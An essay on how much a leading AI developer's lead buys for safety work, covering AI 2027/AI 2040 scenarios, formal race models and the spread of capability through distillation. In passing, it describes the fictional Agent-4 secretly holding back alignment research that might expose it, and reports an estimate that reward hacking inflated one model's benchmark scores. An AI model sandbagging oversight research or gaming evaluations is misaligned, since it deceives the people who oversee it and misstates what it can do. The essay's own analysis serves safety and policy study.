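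In late 2026, China is further behind than DeepCent is in the story, by Epoch AI's average, but OpenAI and Anthropic are within a few months of each other. An American company that slowed down alone today would probably lose first place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. In the story, the President removes the other American companies from the competition by decree. The story's most useful detail is probably that the researchers get their evidence by interrogating Agent-4 itself. They could not have run those interviews a year earlier, which fits Amodei's claim that capable systems teach researchers more.

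### From burning the lead to a ten-year delay

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a series of plans for dealing with misaligned AI, lettered A to D, for different amounts of lead time and political will. A similar series appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), the successor to *AI 2027*. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are two of its six authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. As thezvi summarises the options there, they are:

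- **Plan A:** the United States and China agree to slow down together.
- **Plan B:** the United States sabotages other countries' projects to gain time.
- **Plan C:** the leader "burns the lead", roughly as in *AI 2027* but with a bit more awareness of the danger.
- **Plan D:** everyone races to superintelligence.
- **Plan S:** governments shut all of it down.

Plan C is the plan that relies on the leader's margin, and it needs less outside help than the other plans that involve slowing down. Plan B tries to enlarge the margin by holding the rivals back, which requires a government willing to attack those rivals. Under Plan A, the rivals slow down too, so the size of the lead hardly matters, but two governments that distrust each other have to reach an agreement and then check each other's data centres.

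Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend Plan A, which they call the least bad plan they know of. In their scenario, it delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. In their best-known scenario, AI 2027, the leader solved alignment in about three months. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that a delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the world won't have enough on its current course.

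Greenblatt thinks Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for, partly because a partial or lower-quality version would still help. If the deal is never made, a leader's margin could matter again, and Plan C is the careful company's fallback.

Tom Davidson, one of the critics thezvi discusses, worries that a long delay could create a compute overhang, in which unused computing power piles up during the slowdown and progress leaps ahead when it ends. The same could happen on a smaller scale to a company that pauses its research but keeps receiving chips. Its research would be faster when it resumed, which would help the company stay ahead but leave it less time in the late stage of development, when it needs time most.

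Soares doubts that even ten years would be enough. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he predicts that people working with AI systems on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to it. He still sees some value in Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a full shutdown. If he is right, the months a single company can spare are useful mainly for learning that it should stop.

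### How much a month is worth

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. No company has a lead that long. He wants to gain the time by pacing development across all frontier companies, so that none has to give up a commercial advantage. This would start with outside evaluators working inside the companies, followed by coordination between companies and governments. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts likewise thought no company could credibly slow down alone.

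Whether "greatly" is the right word depends mostly on how long the safety work takes. Suppose the work is equally likely to take any length of time up to some maximum. Then the chance that a given amount of extra time, up to that maximum, is enough equals the extra time divided by the maximum.

| Extra time | If the work takes up to 1 year | If the work takes up to 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (the lead in *AI 2027*) | 17% | 2% |
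| 6 months (Aschenbrenner's delay) | 50% | 5% |
| 2 years (Amodei's upper figure) | 100% | 20% |
| 10 years (the delay in *AI 2040*) | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how much the value of a lead depends on the assumption. A month of lead is worth ten times as much in the middle column as in the last one. Someone who thinks the work needs at least three years would put zero in the first three rows and see no more benefit in a six-month lead than in a two-month one. Soares would presumably put something close to zero in every row.

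Much of the disagreement over whether safety work would take months or years is about whether AI systems can do it. *AI 2027* says that the alignment research in its slowdown scenario would take hundreds of top human researchers many years, but fits into a few months because AI systems do most of the thinking. With a system like Safer-1, a month of research produces as much progress as 20 ordinary months. Agent-4 was faster still, but it was secretly holding back the alignment research that might have exposed it. A developer that wants to fit years of safety work into a short lead therefore has to rely on systems that may not be aligned. *AI 2027* handles this by making the systems' reasoning readable and having people check it, but Soares expects those people to accept wrong answers.

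There is very little evidence to settle the matter. Amodei's claim is a judgement informed by unreleased models and safety research that outsiders don't see, but he has no past critical systems to learn from, because there haven't been any. *AI 2027* tested its ideas in tabletop exercises, but acknowledges that by this stage of the story it is guessing how systems smarter than any person would behave. A developer could collect better data by recording how long it takes to find and fix each serious failure in its current models, and whether the fix still holds in the next model. Leike's figures of nine months and three months are roughly of this kind, but they measure how long it took to produce a model that OpenAI was willing to release, and nobody knows how much risk the work removed.

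## What race models say about lead size and the number of competitors

In the worked example of a six-month lead, the rival did not react to the leader's slowdown. Race models are meant to capture such reactions by having each developer choose the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others choose. The modeller looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

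The race model Bostrom drew on in *Superintelligence* comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It is very simple, but it shows exactly how much safety a given lead allows.

### The rules of the race

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model gives each team a random capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum m. (The paper writes the maximum as µ.) Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so

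score = capability − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Nobody else's precautions matter, since the race ends when the winner finishes.

Complete safety reduces a team's capability by one unit, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of that loss. The maximum capability, m, determines how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If m is 5, two teams will usually differ by more than either could gain by dropping its precautions. If m is 0.1, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by taking no precautions, unless the most capable team also takes almost none.

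A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e, for *enmity*, is how much the teams mind losing to one another. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of e is the harm of losing divided by the harm of a disaster, so a developer that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as coming second has an e of 0.1.

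### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. (The paper writes the gap as Δ.) If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the rival gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, so it can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI then works with a probability just below s − D, and since success is worth 1, that is also its expected payoff. Undercutting the leader pays if

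s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to D/e without tempting its rival. It has no reason to choose a lower one, because it is winning anyway and wants its AI to work. In equilibrium its safety level is D/e, or 1 if D/e exceeds 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the rival could expect a payoff of 0.3 by letting it win and almost 0.4 by undercutting it on safety, so the rival would undercut. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the rival gains nothing by undercutting. With an enmity of 1 and the same lead, the leader settles on a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

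At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. At 0.5 it can be twice the lead, because the rival minds a disaster more than losing and keeps a safety level of 0.2 itself. In both cases the two teams finish with practically the same score, so the leader has used up its whole margin. The formula also gives the lead a team needs for complete safety, which equals the enmity, e. If both developers think a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, a lead of a tenth of the full safety tax would be enough.

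The leader in this model always uses its lead for safety, because it has no other use for it. The model therefore supports the claim that a lead lets a developer put effort into safety without falling behind, but it assumes that the leader will choose to do so.

### What happens with more teams

The formula stays the same with more than two teams. A team in third place would have to give up more safety to win than the runner-up would, so if the runner-up isn't tempted, no team behind it will be either. Five teams with a gap of 0.3 between the top two are therefore safer than two teams with a gap of 0.05. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70% with the five teams and 95% with the two.

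The expected gap between the top two teams shrinks as the number of teams grows. If n teams draw their capabilities at random from 0 to m, the draws divide that range into n + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the average gap between the top two is m/(n + 1). With m = 1, this is about 0.33 for two teams, 0.17 for five and 0.09 for ten. At an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is then 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

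These are averages, and single races vary widely. If one race has two teams and another has five, and all draw from the same range, the five-team race will have the larger gap at the top in two cases out of seven. The number of teams is therefore an unreliable guide to the gap, and it adds no information when the gap itself can be measured.

The expected gap between the top two teams depends on the probability distribution the model uses for capabilities. A uniform distribution has a maximum, so with more teams, the top two tend to be closer to it and to each other. With an exponential distribution, which has no maximum but makes very high values rare, the expected gap would be the same for any number of teams. With a still longer tail, like that of personal wealth, more teams would mean a larger expected gap. Nobody knows which of these distributions best describes the AI industry.

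Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but under their formula the effect depends on which teams merge. The gap between the leader and the next team widens if the leader absorbs the runner-up, but narrows if the second and third teams merge and become more capable as a result.

The number of competitors also matters in a way that the model leaves out. Suppose that a dangerous system stays unbuilt only if every developer able to build it holds back, and that each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them hold back is 64% with two such developers and 33% with five. Developers that are too far behind to build the system don't affect this chance yet. If one company in an industry of five is a year ahead, only the leader has to hold back for now, so the chance is 80%.

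Both the 0.8 and the independence are made up. If the companies follow one another, so that either all hold back or none does, the chance that all hold back is 80% however many there are. But the 0.8 would probably fall as the number of companies rose, because a company has less reason to hold back if it expects a rival not to. If rivals choose independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 80% with one rival but only 41% with four.

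### Leads that nobody can see

The formula D/e holds only if the teams know the gap. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability but nobody else's, and for teams that don't even know their own.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. The size of its lead therefore has no effect on the safety level it chooses in this model. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the formula gives x/2, so a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.45 whether its rival's capability is 0.8 or 0.1. If both teams could see the gap, the same team would choose 0.1 against the closer rival and 0.8 against the more distant one.

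Teams that know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, all choose a safety level of m/(en), capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Maximum capability m | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
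| 5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

The paper's most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows its rival is just behind can see that it must drop a precaution to stay ahead. Without any such information, it can't tell whether dropping the precaution would change who wins, so it would be accepting extra danger for a small improvement in its odds.

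The danger comes from different kinds of race in the two right-hand columns. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, the danger comes from close races, however capable the teams are. As m grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a close race, so public knowledge eventually becomes the more dangerous condition.

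At low enmity and low m, the order can reverse, making a race safer when teams can see each other's capabilities. With two teams and both enmity and m at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if they can and 78% if each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can make a race safer when capabilities are private, because the best of many teams is rarely weak. With m at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%. If capabilities are public, the same change raises it from 10% to 22%.

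### When the better team can lose

Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly ahead may still finish second. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the 2013 model but replace the certain winner with a probability:

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−kG))

Here G is the gap between the two scores, and k is called decisiveness. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has a 60% chance of winning if k is 2 and a 98% chance if k is 20. In the limit as k goes to infinity, the leader is certain to win and the safety level is again D/e.

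More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety changes the odds of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is harmful for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Rivals that find they are far apart compete less, while rivals that find they are close cut corners. The first effect is stronger at low decisiveness, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each developer knowing only its own. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this reverses at a decisiveness of 6, where a gap of 0.2 gives the leader a 77% chance of winning. Developers knowing no one's capability, including their own, is never more dangerous than each knowing only its own.

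The atomic bomb illustrates how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the United States and Britain pressed ahead in secret. If AI follows the same pattern, developers give up little by being careful early on, even when their rivals are close, because nobody can be sure that cutting corners would help. A lead would become most valuable once developers know how to reach the critical capability.

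Their model can also include danger from the loser's carelessness, which is realistic if both sides run risky tests during the race. Each side then gets less benefit from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If both sides contribute equally to the danger, enmity is total and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's safety level affected the risk.

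### Laggards that gamble and laggards that give up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a larger lead can make a race more dangerous, which never happens in the 2013 model. In the 2022 model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they choose whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A laggard can win with an inferior technology, but only by taking more risk than the leader would need for the same performance.

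The laggard's choice is easiest to see in a simplified case with one attempt. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a chance p of winning and a chance q of causing a disaster. Winning spares it the loss e, and a disaster costs it 1 − e more than losing would. It gambles if

p × e > q × (1 − e).

A developer with a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and an enmity of 0.5 gambles, because the chance of winning times enmity (0.15) is greater than the chance of disaster times one minus enmity (0.05). At an enmity of 0.2, the two products are 0.06 and 0.08, so it waits. It also waits if enmity stays at 0.5 but its chance of winning drops to 5%.

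The laggard is most dangerous when it hates to lose and its technology is good enough to have a chance. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can then reach the same performance more safely. A modest lead over such a rival may therefore be worse than no lead. The leader may also respond to a reckless laggard by deploying early itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard minds losing only moderately, or its technology is poor, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that it holds back unless it catches up. Risk is often lowest when the lead is so large that the laggard has little chance even by cutting corners.

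With three states, the effect of the number of competitors depends on their relative positions in the race. One leader with two laggards is safest if enmity is low or inferior technology works badly, and a three-way tie is safest if enmity is high and inferior technology works well. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either.

Making the technology safer can also backfire in this model. In one of the cases Stafford and colleagues plot, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they may hold back. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the total risk, because both states would then always deploy that version.

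Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find a cautious leader facing a reckless laggard. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and don't fear a catastrophe enough, both race. If they fear it enough, both pause. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader in the margin argument is in that last position, since its lead gives it room to pause but pausing gives the laggard a chance to overtake.

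In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such an agreement can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, whether it works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

A laggard may also give up. Economists studied this in models of patent races, where firms spend money on research and the prize goes to whoever finishes first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors (1983), and Harris and Vickers (1985 and 1987), on leapfrogging and how laggards become discouraged. If the leader can match any burst of effort and the laggard can't leapfrog it, the laggard would spend money on research and still lose. It therefore gives up, so even a small lead can be secure.

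In patent race models, the follower gives up because it expects the leader to speed up when challenged. That result is encouraging for the argument that a lead acts as a safety buffer, but it fits AI badly. If the leader pauses for safety, the follower has a reason to start again. Coming second in AI also pays well, so a trailing company has reasons to continue that the loser of a patent race lacks. The patent models also leave out the risk of a shared disaster, so racing in them wastes money but doesn't endanger anyone.

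A careful company's lead protects it for less time when its careless rival moves faster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The game lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. A careful leader loses half a step per round to a careless follower, so it needs a lead of more than 4.5 steps to stay ahead for nine rounds, but only more than one step when two rounds remain.

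### A leader that lets its rival catch up

In most of these models, each side chooses once or the race ends when someone wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, instead models two firms that continuously adjust their speed and earn profits along the way. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

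In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader may first advance some distance past the threshold. It then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up, while the rival continues at full speed. Once the two firms are level and safety research has caught up, both advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

Whether they do this depends on how dangerous racing is. Let h be the rate of disaster from racing, averaged in a suitable way, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level at the threshold can't sustain restraint. If h is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of what the other does is no longer an equilibrium. Between these limits, either racing or restraint is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5,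 the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In one example, the rate is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader's expected profit falls by about 1.5% if it waits for the rival to catch up before racing, and this small loss is enough to make it race at once. If the rival would slow down after drawing level, the same pause leads to permanent restraint.

In the margin argument, the leader pauses because it will still be ahead afterwards. In this model, the leader gives up its whole lead, and the pause is worthwhile because of how the rival behaves once they are level. A lead is useful here mainly because one firm has to slow down first, and the leader's position determines how much danger both firms are in.

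In the newer model, unlike the 2013 one, knowing about a rival's progress also makes restraint easier to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival notices. If firms doing safety research advance at half their top speed, one that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use what they learn only to cut corners, whereas firms that move repeatedly can use it to check on each other and speed up if the other cheats. The newer result is probably the better guide to companies that watch each other's every release, although openness will still let a follower see when the leader is within reach.

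*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between countries, treats the lead as the time the leader has to respond if the follower breaks an agreement, since the follower must first close the gap. A follower that relies little on diffusion, and so does most of its own research, closes the gap faster.

### How much a race speeds up development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of the effect by fitting a model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Three identical labs go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power each may use for capability research, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and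 the 75% is an input to the model. When that input is 25% instead, the contest for first place still accounts for much of the difference in risk.

Each lab races harder when there are more labs. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. More safety research alone also has a limited effect. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%.

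Gan also reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom, who finds that openness tightens the race. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes all its findings, no lab can get ahead by hurrying, so they all slow to the pace they would keep if they coordinated. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them. Partial openness may well be worse than either extreme, since it brings followers closer without removing the prize for being first.

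Because the three labs are identical, the model doesn't test the effect of a lead. But its formula for development time suggests that a lead could provide a larger safety buffer than the earlier example implied. In that example, a leader 18 months from the critical capability, with a rival six months behind, could slow down by at most 25%. In Gan's model, a lab that halves its research computing takes 22.1 months instead of 18, and the leader could divert about 63% of its research computing and still arrive by month 24. A cut adds so little time partly because quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. The lab's stock of chips also doubles every six months, so a slower lab does more of its work with many more chips. The buffer will be smaller if a lab's progress depends more on its researchers than on its chips.

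*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* makes the formal case for having fewer developers and identifies a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from building AGI when the market is smaller than this. When it is larger, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, presumably because a firm that dropped out would still suffer if another firm's AGI caused a disaster. Mergers can help in only some of the cases the paper considers.

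### What developers would have to know

Real developers differ from those in the models. They change their safety plans as they go, and may become much more careful once they believe their own work is dangerous. They also learn from one another, so their capabilities are not independent draws, and the leader's margin over the runner-up is probably smaller than m/(n + 1). The 2013 model leaves out the runner-up once the leader's AI works, but a real runner-up may release an unsafe system a few months later. Some models also assume that no developer has a lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, lists as limitations that it has only two players and treats them as equals.

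The least realistic assumption is that developers know the risk. In the 2013 model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.4 knows that its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. No company can know that probability for a system it hasn't built, and experts disagree widely about the danger. A leader that wrongly believes its system is safe will stop its safety work early, even though its lead gives it time to do more.

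The leader can choose a safety level of D/e, which can exceed its lead, D, because the rival knows that undercutting would be dangerous. A rival that mistakenly sees no danger in dropping its precautions will drop them all, however low its enmity, and the leader must then keep its own safety level below D to beat it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that cuts the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.2, the same as if the two were bitter enemies.

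If developers may disagree about how dangerous AI is, the number of competitors matters even when the leader's gap stays the same. Suppose each rival within reach has an independent 20% chance of seeing no danger. A leader with one such rival then has a 20% chance of facing a developer that sees no danger, and a leader with four has a 59% chance of facing at least one. To choose the right level of safety, the leader would have to know how far behind each rival is and how dangerous that rival thinks AI is.

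## How rivals catch up

The race models mostly assume that each developer builds its capability independently, but real followers get part of theirs from the leader. *Diffusion* is the spread of methods, model outputs, staff, chips or model weights from the leader to others. A *fast follower* is a developer that uses diffusion to reach the leader's level soon afterwards and at lower cost. Diffusion shortens a lead when all developers are working at full speed. It also affects how long the lead would last in a pause, because a leader that stops making progress gives its followers nothing new to copy.

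### Papers, proofs and people

Rivals can get ideas from published research, such as a new way to build or train a model. They can read a paper the day it appears, but they need longer to use it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can stay competitive. It points out that a follower that understood a new method at once would still need a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader gained more ground. The delay is longer if the leader reveals little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers have also had to keep doing their own research. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

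Bostrom makes the best-known argument that publishing research shrinks the leader's margin and so leaves it less room to pause. Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all publish their code and methods, they no longer differ in algorithms, and more of them end up near the front. He also argues that openness could speed up capability research more than safety research, because he expects safety researchers to share most of their work anyway.

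He still favours openness about safety techniques and goals, and he thinks openness in general makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. His argument is strongest for companies with similar numbers of chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, so those two would still be far behind even if they had all of Anthropic's algorithms.

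Even if a leader keeps its methods secret, its breakthrough shows rivals what is possible, and they put their effort into repeating it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals had their own within months. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of the computing power that went into o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that DeepSeek was quicker than many American companies. Rivals can learn from a release like o1 which approach is worth funding, even though they learn very little about how to build the model. The leader can prevent this only by keeping both the model and the news of it secret.

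Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. No one knows how many months a departing researcher takes off a company's lead. Researchers also move in both directions, and richer companies can pay them more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for the cost of living, and says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore probably do more to keep American companies level with one another than to help Chinese companies catch up.

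### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It is controversial when a company does it with a rival's model, against the rival's terms of service.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's outputs to train their own models on an industrial scale. Anthropic said they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running,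 and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, but its post describes the evidence without reproducing the account records and includes no reply from the three companies. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Other sources give its account some support. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest model outputs. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) identifies Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distillation, including from models whose owners don't permit it. The exact numbers come only from Anthropic, but it is hard to doubt that some Chinese developers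 distil American models.

How much Chinese developers gain from distillation is more contested. Cheung calls it essential to the rise of Chinese AI. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, thinks it matters less. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One stage of Olmo 3's training used 20 billion tokens of similar data, so this is enough to improve a model meaningfully. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference, and he doesn't consider distillation crucial even for Moonshot and MiniMax.

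Part of the disagreement may be about which stage of training matters. Beren (2026), whose company Zyphra builds models and distils from others, says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a "cold start". He says the big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning, when the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts don't work as well, so the follower has to run this stage itself, on its own chips. If he is right, distillation gets a follower to this expensive stage sooner but doesn't replace it.

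In DeepSeek's own results, distilled models kept more of R1's performance in mathematics than in graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion active parameters, nearly as many as R1's 37 billion, scored 94.3% on a mathematics test and 62.1% on a science test, compared with R1's 97.3% and 71.5%. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but 33.8% in science. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower get several times more out of its computing power, but not ten times more.

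Some rivals need distillation more than others. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, labs distill mainly because they lack good training data, and those inside large technology companies can often use data from the rest of the business. Blocking distillation would therefore slow an independent lab like Moonshot more than a lab inside one of these companies.

### Weights and chips

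Open weights give followers a finished model that they can modify, distil and study. Because the best models are closed, open weights rarely bring a follower level with the leader. But they let a newcomer start from the best open model, only a few months behind the leader, so more developers are within reach of the lead. Newcomers still need chips. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

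Open models can also shrink a lead by taking customers from the leader. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that open models deter investment in AI infrastructure. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but the argument is plausible, since the leader's revenue pays for much of its research.

A rival that steals a closed model's weights gets the leader's full capability as soon as it has the copy and the chips to run it. No other way of catching up is as fast. But the rival gets only one model, without the experience of building it, and has to develop the next one itself. Concern about such theft rests more on forecasts, such as Aschenbrenner's, than on past thefts of frontier models. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals a model from OpenBrain, the leading developer, early in the year and is still about two months behind in the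 autumn.

A follower needs chips to use what it has learned, and they are slow to accumulate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also gets American chips illegally. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Lambert thinks it is much easier for a Chinese lab to get access to a banned model than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips and set them up. Distillation partly substitutes for chips, because the leader's hardware produces the training data.

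### Does a follower need a leader?

If Chinese developers mostly copy American ones, they would slow down when the Americans did. The newsletter essay *America First* suggests that American companies could therefore set the pace of AI progress worldwide without a treaty, though it acknowledges that this is speculation.

The essay mentions a rough estimate by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, which the blogger Zvi reproduces in full in *On Kimi K3*. Leech was explaining why K3's benchmark gains were so large, not what drives Chinese open models in general.

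| Contribution to Kimi K3's outsized benchmark gains | Leech's guess |
|---|---|
| Training towards benchmarks | 25% |
| Training towards common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how tests award points) | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that Western frontier models did not already have | 10% |
| Underlying gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

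On these figures, about two-thirds of the gains exaggerate what K3 can do. Distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 35 percentage points, or roughly two-fifths. That would make K3 substantially dependent on distillation, but Leech labelled the breakdown "My guess", and *America First* says it is unclear how confident he is in it. Lambert thinks distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to K3. Moonshot says that its changes to the model's design, training and data made K3 about two and a half times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability.

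The steady gap between American and Chinese models could arise whether followers copy the leader or do all their own research with a constant share of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI prefers the second explanation, though only as a weak guess.

A leader that stands still would give better evidence of whether rivals can advance without copying it. Something close to this happened during GPT-4's year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, when Anthropic kept improving without a better public model to copy and overtook GPT-4. But Anthropic was a well-funded American company, and a Chinese developer with far fewer chips might have stalled. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks China would find it difficult and expensive to move from following to leading, and that this would take a while even if America paused.

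Lambert argues that a model can surpass the one it learned from. For a time Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than its larger Claude Opus, partly, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. Most followers probably depend on the leader for some of their progress and could continue without it, but more slowly.

### A follower that closes part of the gap

A simple invented model shows what partial dependence would do to a lead. Suppose the leader gains 1.2 points a month on a capability index, roughly the recent pace on Epoch AI's. The follower makes some progress by itself and gets the rest from diffusion:

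follower's monthly gain = 0.6 + 0.15 × gap

The gap settles at 4 points, where the follower gains 1.2 points a month, the same as the leader. If the gap were wider, the follower would have more to copy and would gain on the leader, and if it were narrower, the follower would fall back. At the leader's pace, 4 points equal 3.3 months of progress.

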